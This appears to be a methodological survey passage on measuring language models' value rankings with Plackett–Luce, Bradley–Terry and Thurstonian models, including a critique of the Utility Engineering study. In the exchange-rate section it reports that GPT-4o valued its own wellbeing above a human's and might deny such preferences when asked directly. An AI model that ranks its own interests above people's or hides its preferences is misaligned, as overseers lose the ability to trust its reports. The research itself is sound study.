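A model with perfectly stable strengths gives the correct ranking in only one list out of five, though that ranking is still the most likely of the 24 possible. The next most likely ranking puts honesty before harm avoidance and has probability 0.13, while the reverse of the correct ranking has probability of about 0.003.

Two lists from this model are identical only about 10% of the time. Their expected τ is also low. If a ranking puts *i* above *j* with probability *p*, that pair adds (2p − 1)² on average to the numerator of τ. Averaging over the six pairs gives

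(3 × 0.111 + 2 × 0.360 + 0.605) / 6 ≈ 0.28.

Differing lists therefore don't prove that a model's priorities are unstable. To check whether changing the wording of a prompt causes real instability, the experimenter can compare the average τ between pairs of lists from the same wording with the average τ between pairs from different wordings. If the second average is clearly lower, the wording affects the lists.

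For the same reason, a single list is weak evidence of a priority. One in three lists from this model puts honesty above harm avoidance, even though harm avoidance is twice as strong. If each pick is a single token, halving the temperature raises the share of correct rankings from 20% to 46%.

With many lists, standard software can estimate the strengths by finding those that make the observed rankings most probable. Turner and colleagues point out that this calculation depends on which values the model could have chosen. If it named its top five out of twelve, each pick competed with all the values not yet named, whereas if it ranked five values that the experimenter had drawn from the twelve, each pick competed only with what remained of those five. Many programs handle only one of these cases. They also point out that if a value comes first in every list, no finite strength fits best,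 because a larger one always fits better. Turner and colleagues' software avoids this by adding a few artificial comparisons, which pull the strengths slightly towards equality.

The Plackett–Luce model is poorly suited to free lists, because nobody knows the full set of values the language model was choosing from. It works much better for rankings of a fixed set.

### Weaknesses of lists and rankings

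Salience measures how readily something comes to mind, so a value that a model mentions often may matter little in its decisions. *Assessing attention towards plants* illustrates this with a test of what people remember from a picture. If nearly everyone recalled a car first, the car would have a salience score close to 1, even if they didn't care about it.

Free lists can also miss values that appear elsewhere in a model's answers. Ye and colleagues searched the words that Biedma and colleagues had collected and found no close match for three of Schwartz's values: achievement, self-direction and hedonism. All three appeared when models gave advice, such as encouraging someone to take a difficult course for their career. But such advice may reflect the user's goals more than the model's priorities.

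The Plackett–Luce model assumes that earlier choices affect later ones only by removing options. *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2019) tested this assumption on data such as election ballots and sushi rankings. Models that let the available options influence each other predicted new rankings better than Plackett–Luce did. Their advantage was small for first place and much larger for later places.

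A language model's second-ranked value may not be the one it would choose if the first were unavailable, because the model writes each item after reading the ones before it. A model that has written "helpful" may continue with "honest, harmless" because the three words form a stock phrase about AI assistants. Honesty would then come second even if the model would have chosen a different value from those remaining. One check is to remove the first value, ask for the most important of the rest in a new conversation, and see whether the answer matches the value it usually ranks second.

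Stock phrases do not explain every such ranking, since Gemma4-31B also put helpfulness, honesty and fairness first in the separate paired choices of *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026). But training may still have taught a model to favour familiar words. Biedma and colleagues found far more variety in lists from models that had not been trained to act as assistants, with 564 distinct words among only 11,652. One of these models listed family, money and religion among its values, much as a person might on a web page. A writing habit can also determine the whole order of a list. Some models in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) named animals only in alphabetical order.

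Supplying the values creates another problem, because their order in the prompt can carry over into the answer. The clearest evidence comes from product recommendations. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 ranked the same product noticeably higher when it came first in the supplied list than when it came tenth or twentieth. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) proposes shuffling the list repeatedly, averaging τ between the answers, and treating a low average as a sign of sensitivity to order. But sampling noise alone can also produce a low average, as the 0.28 in the running example shows.

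A better check is to calculate τ between each supplied order and the order that the model returns. With random shuffling, the average τ should be close to 0 if the supplied order has no influence. If the model sometimes copies the supplied order, shuffling keeps the values in the same overall order, but the estimated gaps between them still shrink. Suppose a model with the strengths in the example copies the supplied order half the time. Harm avoidance then comes before honesty with probability 0.58 instead of 0.67, and the estimated odds fall from 2 to 1 to 1.4 to 1.

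Finally, a single list puts the values in one order, so it cannot contain a cycle even if the model's choices between pairs form one. A lack of cycles also doesn't show that a ranking is stable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the example of a program that picks a random order each time. Each of its rankings is free of cycles, but the rankings do not agree with each other. When they had real models compare pairs of people in need of housing or emergency care, a Llama model's choices contained the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model's rankings agreed best from run to run.

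A cycle can still appear when an experimenter pools many lists. Suppose a model gives these three rankings equally often: (1) harm avoidance, honesty, autonomy; (2) honesty, autonomy, harm avoidance; and (3) autonomy, harm avoidance, honesty. Harm avoidance then comes before honesty in two-thirds of the lists, honesty before autonomy in two-thirds, and autonomy before harm avoidance in two-thirds.

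## Paired choices and the Bradley–Terry model

In a paired-choice design, the language model sees only two values at a time and picks one. Each pair gets its own conversation, so earlier picks cannot influence later ones as they can in a list, and the answers can form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the counts of these picks into a latent score for each value. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the Bradley–Terry model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and lists sports rankings and the training of language models on human feedback among its uses.

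There is some evidence that language models compare things better than they rate them. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models place political texts on scales, such as how negative a campaign advertisement is. Paired comparisons gave better measurements than direct ratings from 1 to 9, which bunched at a few numbers. Ratings averaged over the model's token probabilities did better still, but this only works for models that expose those probabilities.

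### Collecting the choices

The four values in the running example make six pairs. An experimenter could show each pair in both orders under nine wordings and collect five answers to each version. That gives 2 × 9 × 5 = 90 answers per pair and 540 in total. The program should store the pair, order, wording, raw reply and choice for every answer.

Longer lists can be scored without comparing every pair. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two films they preferred. Their 200 films make 19,900 pairs, but each run used only 4,000 comparisons. The early comparisons covered all the films, and later ones concentrated on films with similar scores. Pairs with similar scores are more informative because the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where *p* is the choice probability.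 In the running example, p(1 − p) is 0.22 for neighbouring values and 0.10 for harm avoidance against fairness.

The model may refuse to choose or write something that the program cannot read as either option. Refusals and unreadable replies need separate counts for each pair and order, because an unreadable reply may be a formatting problem, while a refusal is a response to the question. Suppose a model picks honesty 40 times and autonomy 20 times, and refuses 30 times. Honesty wins 67% of the usable answers but only 44% of all answers, and a reader needs both figures.

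The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It drops refusals and unreadable replies before fitting. But its published file of individual pairs uses the label "tie" both for refusals and for pairs where the choice changed with the order of the options, so anyone reusing the file cannot tell from the label which of the two happened.

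### Fitting the scores

If value *i* has strength α<sub>i</sub> and latent score u<sub>i</sub> = ln α<sub>i</sub>, the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

p<sub>ij</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> / (α<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>j</sub>) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>))).

The log odds, ln(p<sub>ij</sub>/(1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)), are therefore just the difference u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>. With *a<sub>ij</sub>* again standing for the number of times the model chose *i* over *j*, the log-likelihood of all the answers is

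ℓ = Σ<sub>i<j</sub> [a<sub>ij</sub> ln p<sub>ij</sub> + a<sub>ji</sub> ln(1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)].

Fitting means finding the scores that make ℓ as large as possible. At that maximum, the number of wins the formula predicts for each value equals that value's actual number of wins.

If the 90 answers per pair match the running example's probabilities exactly, the stronger value wins 60 times against a value one place below it, 72 times against a value two places below and 80 times against a value three places below.

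| Value | Wins against the other three | Total wins | Fitted strength | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance | 60 + 72 + 80 | 212 | 8 | 2.079 |
| Honesty | 30 + 60 + 72 | 162 | 4 | 1.386 |
| Autonomy | 18 + 30 + 60 | 108 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Fairness | 10 + 18 + 30 | 58 | 1 | 0 |

The counts give the score gaps directly. Neighbouring values have odds of 60 to 30, so their scores differ by ln 2 = 0.693. The other odds, 72 to 18 and 80 to 10, give gaps of ln 4 and ln 8, which are exactly two and three times as large. Real counts rarely agree this exactly, so the fitted scores only approximate the gaps from individual pairs.

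Zermelo's algorithm finds the compromise by repetition. It starts with equal strengths, then replaces each one with

α<sub>i</sub> ← (total wins of *i*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> [n<sub>ij</sub> / (α<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>j</sub>)],

where *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of answers for the pair. In the example, the ratio of harm avoidance to fairness is 3.7 after one round and 5.5 after two, and it approaches 8 as the rounds continue. Standard statistical software gets the same result by treating the problem as a logistic regression.

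Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the experimenter has to fix the zero point. The table sets fairness to 0, and another common choice is to make the scores add up to 0. The unit is also a convention. The Center for AI Safety converts its scores to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying them by 400/ln 10 and adding 1,500. On that scale, neighbouring values in the example would be 120 points apart.

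The comparisons must also connect all the items, at minimum through a chain of pairs that reaches every value. If the experimenter asked only about harm avoidance against honesty and autonomy against fairness, there would be no way to rank the first two values against the last two. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had 11 options, which gave 55 possible pairs. They started with 11 pairs that formed a closed loop through all the options, added 13 more, and kept the other 31 for testing.

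A connected design can still fail to give finite best scores if the answers are too one-sided. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite scores, which Ford proved in 1957: however the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that beat an item in the other. If fairness never wins, for example, it has no finite best score, just like a value that comes first in every list. Such one-sided results are common in small designs. With one answer per pair, fairness loses all three of its comparisons with probability 2/3 × 4/5 × 8/9, or 47%.

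Jee and Shaw added a small number of artificial wins, the same remedy as for rankings. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (Turner and Firth, 2025), the guide to a widely available program, describes a bias-corrected fit that always gives finite scores. With either method, the score of a value that never won depends partly on the correction, so researchers should flag that score when they report the results.

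### Terms for position and slant

If the option shown first has an advantage, the fit can estimate that advantage along with the scores:

ln(p<sub>ij</sub>/(1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)) = u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub> + δz,

where *z* is 1 when *i* comes first and −1 when *j* does. The scores then describe choices with the position advantage removed.

Showing both orders equally often does not fully replace this term. Suppose honesty has twice the strength of autonomy, and coming first doubles an option's odds, so δ = ln 2. Honesty's odds are then 4 to 1 when it comes first (72 wins out of 90) and 1 to 1 when it comes second (45 out of 90). Pooling the two orders gives honesty 65% of the wins, or odds of 1.9 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. If coming first multiplied the odds by eight, the pooled share would fall to 57% and the odds to 1.3 to 1. As with shuffled lists, pooling preserves the ranking of the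 values but understates the gap between them.

A fit with the position term alone also provides a baseline for judging predictions. Boresta and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B choose between plans for an emergency department in the role of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. Each plan was described by two outcomes, its waiting time and its opening hours. A fit that used both outcomes and the position predicted between 85.5% and 90.3% of the choices on new pairs, depending on the role. The position term alone gave exactly the same accuracy, because both fits always predicted that the model would pick the first option. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the outcomes clearly improved the predicted probabilities in two of the three roles.

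Questions can also favour one value through their content. A user who writes "be blunt, I can take it" pushes the answer towards honesty. The same kind of term handles this:

ln(p<sub>ij</sub>/(1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)) = u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub> + δz + βs,

where *s* is 1 if the question leans towards *i*, −1 if it leans towards *j*, and 0 if it is neutral. Without the slant term, an uneven mix of questions can produce a priority that does not exist. If honesty and autonomy are equally strong, a slant triples the odds, and three-quarters of the questions lean towards honesty, then honesty wins 62.5% of the time.

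The model assumes that each added term has the same effect on the log odds for every pair. An experimenter can test this assumption by estimating the effect separately for different groups of pairs.

### Uncertainty

If all 540 answers in the example were independent, the gap of 0.69 between harm avoidance and honesty would have a standard error of 0.17, and a 95% interval for the odds would run from about 1.4 to 2.8. The 90 direct comparisons alone would give a standard error of 0.22. The other pairs help because harm avoidance and honesty are also compared with the same other values. Reporting intervals for gaps is better than reporting them for single scores, because the value whose score is fixed at 0 has a standard error of 0 by definition, however few answers involve it.

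But the answers are not independent. The 60 answers that share a wording (ten for each of six pairs) also share that wording's effect on the model's choices. Repeats at temperature 0 are even less independent. When Jee and Shaw repeated comparisons ten times at that setting, between 95.9% and 100% of the answers matched the majority, depending on the model. Counting these repeats as new evidence makes the standard errors too small.

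The remedy is to resample whole wordings. The experimenter draws nine wordings at random from the nine used, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a wording is drawn, all its answers are included, for all pairs and both orders. The experimenter then refits the scores, repeats the process at least a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results for each gap as its interval. If the items are cases of conflict, the experimenter should resample whole cases in the same way. Boresta and colleagues followed this principle when they resampled whole clinic descriptions to estimate how much models' ratings changed, and when they kept both orders of a pair together to compare predictions.

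With only nine wordings, the interval will tend to be too narrow. Resampling also cannot account for kinds of wording that the experimenter never tried.

### Orderings from cyclic choices

The fit returns scores for any set of connected answers, even if they contradict each other. Suppose a model gives 90 answers for each pair of values, choosing harm avoidance over honesty in 66, honesty over autonomy in 60, and autonomy over harm avoidance in 60. These majority choices form a cycle. When every pair has the same number of answers, the fitted scores follow the order of total wins, which here are 96 for harm avoidance, 90 for autonomy and 84 for honesty. The fit therefore ranks autonomy above honesty, although the model chose honesty over autonomy two-thirds of the time.

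An ordering is therefore no evidence that the choices were coherent. Checking the fitted probabilities for cycles does not help either, because the formula forces them to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as Fang and colleagues explain. This means that if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half, then A must beat C with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two.

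The experimenter can detect the problem by comparing the fitted probabilities with the observed shares. In the cyclic example, the fitted probability of choosing honesty over autonomy is 48%, but the observed share is 67%, more than three standard errors higher. The experimenter can also count cycles in the raw choices. Jee and Shaw found cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of film triples, depending on the model, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

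### A ranking of 3,302 values

The largest application of this method to values began with a dataset that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) built for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, to find gaps in the documents that companies write to guide their models' behaviour. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's real conversations. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 wrote a user request for each pair that put the two values in tension, along with versions slanted towards one value or the other. More than 410,000 requests remained after the team removed failed attempts.

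Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses for each value, from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and an automated grader scored the models' answers on these scales. Zhang and colleagues then selected 43,960 varied requests on which the models' scores differed widely.

In the LessWrong post *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, Tim treated each of these requests as a contest between its two values and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model for each language model. Tim counted 3,302 values. The fit included a slant term for requests phrased to favour one side. Tim describes this term in words, and it corresponds to βs above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked respect for copyright very high and Grok-4 did not. The rankings of Claude and Grok were negatively correlated.

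These contests differ from forced choices because the language model never picks between the two values. In one example from the post, a volunteer on a child abuse case asks how the police recover deleted files. The values are "legal justice" and "experience sharing", which hardly conflict, and the request leans towards legal justice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, and the grader scored its answer 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. If the higher score wins, legal justice wins this contest, even though the answer scored below the midpoint on both values.

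Each value appears in only about 27 requests on average, and the requests cover less than 1% of the 5.4 million possible pairs, so most of the ranking depends on chains of indirect comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also kept the requests on which models disagreed, so the data exaggerate the differences between models. This may explain part of the negative correlation between Claude and Grok.

Tim tested the scores on 50 random splits of the requests, each time fitting them to 90% of the requests and predicting the winners in the other 10%. The share of winners predicted correctly, called the held-out accuracy, varied widely between models.

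| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

All five models are much older than the strongest models of December 2026. Every figure is above the 50% expected from guessing, so the scores help somewhat in predicting how each model answers new requests. The low figures may arise because a model has weak priorities, priorities that change with the situation, or answers that are hard to grade. Even someone who knew the exact strengths in the running example would correctly predict only 75% of single choices, averaged over the six pairs. Jee and Shaw therefore compared accuracy with the maximum that each model's consistency allowed. Their scores predicted 69% to 83% of choices on unused film pairs, which was 82% to 90% of that maximum.

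Guessing is too weak a baseline for the high figures. Comparing them with predictions from the slant alone would show how much the value scores add, as the position-only fit did for the emergency department choices. Splitting the data by scenario would also be a stricter test than splitting it at random, because a random split may put versions of the same scenario on both sides.

Tim also used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, to check whether the scores held up in longer conversations. In Petri, one model converses with the model under test, and a grader rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the tested model expresses each value. Claude Opus 4.5 selected twenty value pairs, and Tim ran each pair four times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-4. For all four models, the value with the higher Bradley–Terry score got the higher rating in conversation more often than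 chance would predict.

The agreement was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its scores were closer together. Its score for "dramatic craft" was 1.73 higher than for "narrative restraint", which implies that it would choose drama 85% of the time. Grok-4's gap for the same pair was 7.10, which implies more than 99.9%. The scores were less reliable for comparing models with each other, because they predicted which of two models would favour a value more strongly only for some pairs of models.

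Tim concludes that a large gap between two values, in a model with good held-out accuracy, probably reflects a priority that holds across many situations. The conversations support this for the kind of pairs tested, which Tim chose because the scores predicted strong preferences and clear differences between models. They provide little evidence about the many values near the middle of the ranking, where gaps are small and a few more requests could change the order.

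## Thurstonian models and the claim that models have utilities

The Bradley–Terry model gives each value a single fixed score. The Thurstonian model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, assumes that an item's felt worth varies from one occasion to the next, and that the item with the higher worth on a given occasion wins. If honesty has a higher average worth than autonomy, it wins most of the time, but it can lose when its worth is unusually low or autonomy's is unusually high. In 2025, researchers used this model to argue that large language models have utilities, and much of the later work on model preferences copies their method.

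### Means and variances

Let U(o) be the worth of item *o* on one occasion. The model assumes that U(o) follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). If the worths of two items vary independently, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The chooser picks *x* whenever this difference is positive, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

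where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The mean μ is the item's latent score.

A simpler form gives every item the same variance. The experimenter can then choose the unit so that the difference between two worths has a standard deviation of 1, which leaves P(x over y) = Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)). In the running example, spacing the four values 0.43 apart gives nearly the same probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model.

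| Distance between the two values | Bradley–Terry | Thurstonian, steps of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| One place | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Two places | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| Three places | 0.889 | 0.901 |

The two models differ by at most 1.2 percentage points. With 90 answers for a pair, the standard error of a share near 0.89 is 3.3 points, so an ordinary experiment cannot distinguish them. They also rarely order the items differently.

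The two models' predictions differ more for items far apart. If two items were ten such steps apart, the weaker one would win about once in 1,000 choices under Bradley–Terry but once in 117,000 under the Thurstonian model. One surprising answer therefore shifts the Thurstonian scores more.

The choice between the Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models is mostly a matter of convenience, although there is a theoretical reason to prefer the Bradley–Terry curve for language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that answers with a single token follows a logit rule exactly, because the sampling formula turns the tokens' raw scores into probabilities that way. With two labels at temperature 1, the log odds are the difference between the labels' raw scores. But this holds for only one prompt at a time. The raw score of the label for honesty may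 depend on which value it is compared with, and averaging over orders and wordings also changes the shape of the curve.

The units need attention because the same choices give steps of 0.69 in Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 in the form above. Some programs instead set each item's own standard deviation to 1, which makes the steps 0.61.

### What separate variances add

Separate variances let the model describe an item whose worth is unusually changeable. Suppose honesty and loyalty both have a mean of 1 and thrift has a mean of 0. Honesty and thrift have standard deviations of 1, but loyalty's is 3, perhaps because it sometimes suggests standing by a friend and sometimes covering up for an employer. The formula then gives these probabilities:

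- honesty over thrift, 0.76
- loyalty over thrift, 0.62
- honesty over loyalty, 0.50

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can produce this pattern, because two values that tie with each other would have to do equally well against thrift. The pattern also breaks strong stochastic transitivity, which would require loyalty to beat thrift at least 76% of the time. Chawla and colleagues list Thurstone's model among those that satisfy this condition, but they are assuming that the noise has the same distribution for every item.

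The extra flexibility requires more data. With *n* items, the model has to estimate 2*n* − 2 numbers, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Four items require six numbers and give only six pairs, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence for the model. Twenty items require 38 numbers and give 190 pairs, which is more than enough to test the model.

The experimenter also needs pairs in which the model sometimes picks each option. If it picks honesty over thrift every time, the answers show which mean is higher but hardly constrain the variances. The experimenter should therefore compare each item repeatedly with each of several others that have similar means. Even then, a large variance doesn't identify its cause, which may be ambiguity in the item's meaning or the model's reaction to the wording or position of the options.

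### The design of Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) set the pattern for these studies. It compared 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence, including receiving $10, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, Japan granting citizenship to some AIs, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The team tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. The strongest, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind the best models of December 2026.

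Each prompt began "The following two options describe observations about the state of the world." It then showed the outcomes as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told the model to reply with only the letter. In most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always answered "A" would have a choice probability of one half. They interpreted such answers as a sign of indifference.

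Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore chose pairs actively, using the answers so far to decide what to ask next:

1. Draw random pairs so that every outcome appears equally often, collect the answers and fit a Thurstonian model.
2. For each pair not yet asked, calculate the gap between the two fitted means and count how many comparisons the two outcomes have already been in.
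3. Select pairs that are low on both measures. If there are too few, relax the limits, then fill any remaining places with random pairs.
4. Collect answers for the selected pairs, refit the model and return to step 2.

This concentrates the questions on outcomes whose order is still unclear. The procedure was more accurate than random selection with the same number of queries. Mazeika later said the team sampled about 2n log n pairs for *n* outcomes. With natural logarithms, that is roughly 6,200 pairs, or 5% of the total.

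Held-out accuracy depends on how the test pairs were chosen, because a random pair is usually easier to predict than a pair with similar scores. An optional last step of the procedure fills in some unasked pairs with the fitted Thurstonian model's confident predictions, then refits the model. Those filled-in answers are not evidence about the language model, so they don't belong in the test data.

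### The evidence for utilities

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive answers with fewer cycles. In random sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for coin flips. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices on test pairs more accurately.

That accuracy is for predicting the option a model chose most often in each pair, not single answers, which matters when comparing studies. In the running example, the ceiling on accuracy would rise from 75% for single answers to 100% for majority choices, given enough answers per pair.

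A further test concerned lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a lottery *L* gives outcome *o* with probability p(o), an agent that follows expected utility theory values it at

U(L) = Σ<sub>o</sub> p(o) U(o).

Comparing a lottery's utility with the expected utility of its outcomes tests more than the order of the outcomes. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 10, but a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1 on the first scale and 5 on the second. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries as well as to simple outcomes and found that the two quantities were closer in larger models. The result held even when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to judge them, for example how likely each party was to win the next US presidential election. This supports treating the utilities as an interval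 scale, although a model that can calculate a bet's expected value might pass the money lotteries through arithmetic alone.

The team also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, to estimate each outcome's mean and variance. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the directly fitted utilities did. So the model's internal activity contains information about its preferences when it reads a single outcome. One sceptical reader noted that larger models also give a probe more internal features to work with, so the trend would be stronger evidence if probes for unrelated quantities improved less with model size.

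Finally, the researchers asked questions without listing options, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and separately fitted utilities to the possible answers. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the forced choices are not just an artefact of having to answer "A" or "B", but the open questions are still about what the model would do in an imaginary situation.

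### What a good fit shows

A good fit on held-out pairs shows that one number per outcome summarizes how a model chooses among those outcomes when asked that question. It does not show that the model cares about the outcomes, since the alphabetical program would pass the same test. It also does not show that the model will work towards them. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment, highly ranked outcomes failed as incentives even though all 28 sets of utilities, fitted with this method, had held-out accuracy above 85%.

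High accuracy may also reflect little more than a rough sorting into good, neutral and bad. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1 in December 2025, using 48 teaching principles written in German. Each principle had one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that violated it, making 144 scenarios and 10,296 pairs. The model answered each pair ten times, and the fitted utilities matched its preferred option in 92.79% of pairs. The fit used every pair, so this is not held-out accuracy.

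A chooser could always prefer a good scenario to a neutral one and a neutral one to a bad one, but pick at random within each group. Two-thirds of the pairs are between groups, so someone who knew only the groups would predict about 84% of its choices, which makes 92.79% less impressive than it looks. However, this chooser would produce cycles in 2.7% of triples, whereas Autenrieth found them in 0.22% (22 in 10,000). GPT-5.1 therefore had a fairly consistent order within the groups too. When outcomes range from a gift of $10 to an asteroid impact, easy comparisons could likewise account for much of the accuracy. An experimenter can check this by reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar scores.

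The claim that coherence grows with scale has not held up as a general rule. Ajayi and colleagues built their ladders of improving outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model's choices followed the ladder in 25.3% of tests, the middle one's in 54.1% and the largest one's in 41.3%. With reasoning, the figures were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one in both settings. However, companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes any comparison by size harder to interpret.

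### Exchange rates

Utilities can also show how much of one thing a model would apparently give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues described outcomes as quantities, such as saving *N* people in a given country from a terminal illness. After fitting the Thurstonian model as before, they drew a curve through the means for each good *X*:

U<sub>X</sub>(N) = a<sub>X</sub> ln N + b<sub>X</sub>.

The logarithm means that every doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. The number *M* of good *Y* that is worth as much as *N* of good *X* is the point where the two curves have the same height:

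M = exp((a<sub>X</sub> ln N + b<sub>X</sub> − b<sub>Y</sub>) / a<sub>Y</sub>).

By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers stress that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

The curves usually fit the data closely, and the team excluded any good whose mean squared error was above 0.05. But an exchange rate can be large even when the preference is modest. Suppose both countries' curves have a slope of 0.3, Japan's curve is higher by 0.69, and every outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 1. When the two groups have equal numbers of lives, the model chooses to save the Japanese group 69% of the time, and the exchange rate is exp(0.69/0.3), or 10 to 1. If the slopes were 0.6, the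 model would choose the Japanese group just as often, but the rate would be 3.2 to 1.

The slope matters so much because it measures how strongly the model responds to quantity. At a slope of 0.3, the model would choose to save ten people over one person from the same country only 69% of the time. An exchange rate of 10 to 1 may therefore come from weak sensitivity to quantity as much as from bias between countries. If the two slopes differ, the rate also changes with the quantity, so no single number describes it. A report of an exchange rate should include the fitted slopes, the range of quantities tested and the choice probabilities for equal quantities.

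### Objections and replies

The paper drew detailed criticism online soon after its release, and Mazeika answered much of it. Several critics objected to the phrase "willing to trade". It suggests that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person when giving military advice or comparing charities, but the experiment included neither task. Mazeika replied that preferences about hypothetical situations are worth studying in their own right. A person who says they hate people from some country is worrying even without evidence that they would hurt anyone. That is a fair defence of the research question, but it does not support predictions about how a model would give military advice or compare charities.

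Another critic reran parts of the study and argued that models interpreted the question differently from the researchers. When asked to choose between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30, GPT-4o-mini chose the money with a probability of 68%. Its explanation suggested that it was comparing two pieces of good news and had not understood that the person would die if it took the money. The critic then rewrote the options to state both consequences, so the choice was between saving the person and receiving no money, or receiving $30 and letting the person die. GPT-4o-mini now saved the person more than 99.9% of the time. When the critic reran the full experiment with this wording, the differences between nationalities and religions also shrank greatly for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

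Mazeika could not reproduce the choice of $30 and found that the model chose the life-saving option more than 95% of the time. When the critic repeated the prompt, the model's probabilities changed between runs. Mazeika added that the sums of money ended up near the bottom of the fitted ranking anyway, and that the prompt was meant to ask about the state of the world that a piece of news implies. On that view, the new wording describes different states, so different utilities are to be expected.

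This reply defends the method but limits what can be concluded from the result. If the utilities belong to news items, a model could give saving Americans a lower score without valuing American lives less, because the news may also change what it infers about the rest of the world. Mazeika thought this was unlikely for terminal illness, which occurs everywhere. Mazeika also agreed that a model has no single utility function, and reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. The published rates are therefore best read as describing how models answer one kind of question without reasoning first.

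The critic also found cases where the fitted utilities ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although models normally choose the larger sum when asked directly. Mazeika attributed these reversals to noise from sampling only some of the pairs, and said that asking about all of them often restored the correct order. An experimenter can include a few pairs with an obvious answer to check how far apart two scores must be before the fit orders them reliably.

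### Later uses and decisiveness

Later studies have applied the method in other settings. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes how Ren and colleagues used it to measure what they call experienced utility. They placed pairs of conversations in a language model's context as if it had taken part in them, then recorded which one it preferred. The fitted model predicted 84.6% of preferences, and probes of the language model's internal activity predicted 82.9%. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) fits separate utilities to 50 outcomes for each deployment context, to test whether utilities and exchange rates are properties of the model or of the context.

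Other researchers use the fitted utilities to detect damage from training. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note from the group Arcadia Alignment, scores how decisive a model's preferences are on a scale from 0 to 1. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, give the formula. This decisiveness score is the average of

|2P(x over y) − 1|

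over all pairs of items, where P is the fitted probability. It is 0 if every choice is a coin flip and 1 if every choice is certain. The running example scores 0.50.

Because the score uses fitted probabilities instead of observed shares, strong but contradictory choices do not count as decisive. In the earlier example of cyclic choices, the observed shares would give an average of 0.38, but the fitted probabilities give 0.06. A low score can therefore mean either weak or inconsistent preferences, and the experimenter has to look at the observed shares to tell which. The score also depends on temperature. Halving the temperature in the running example raises the score from 0.50 to 0.76 without changing the order of the values.

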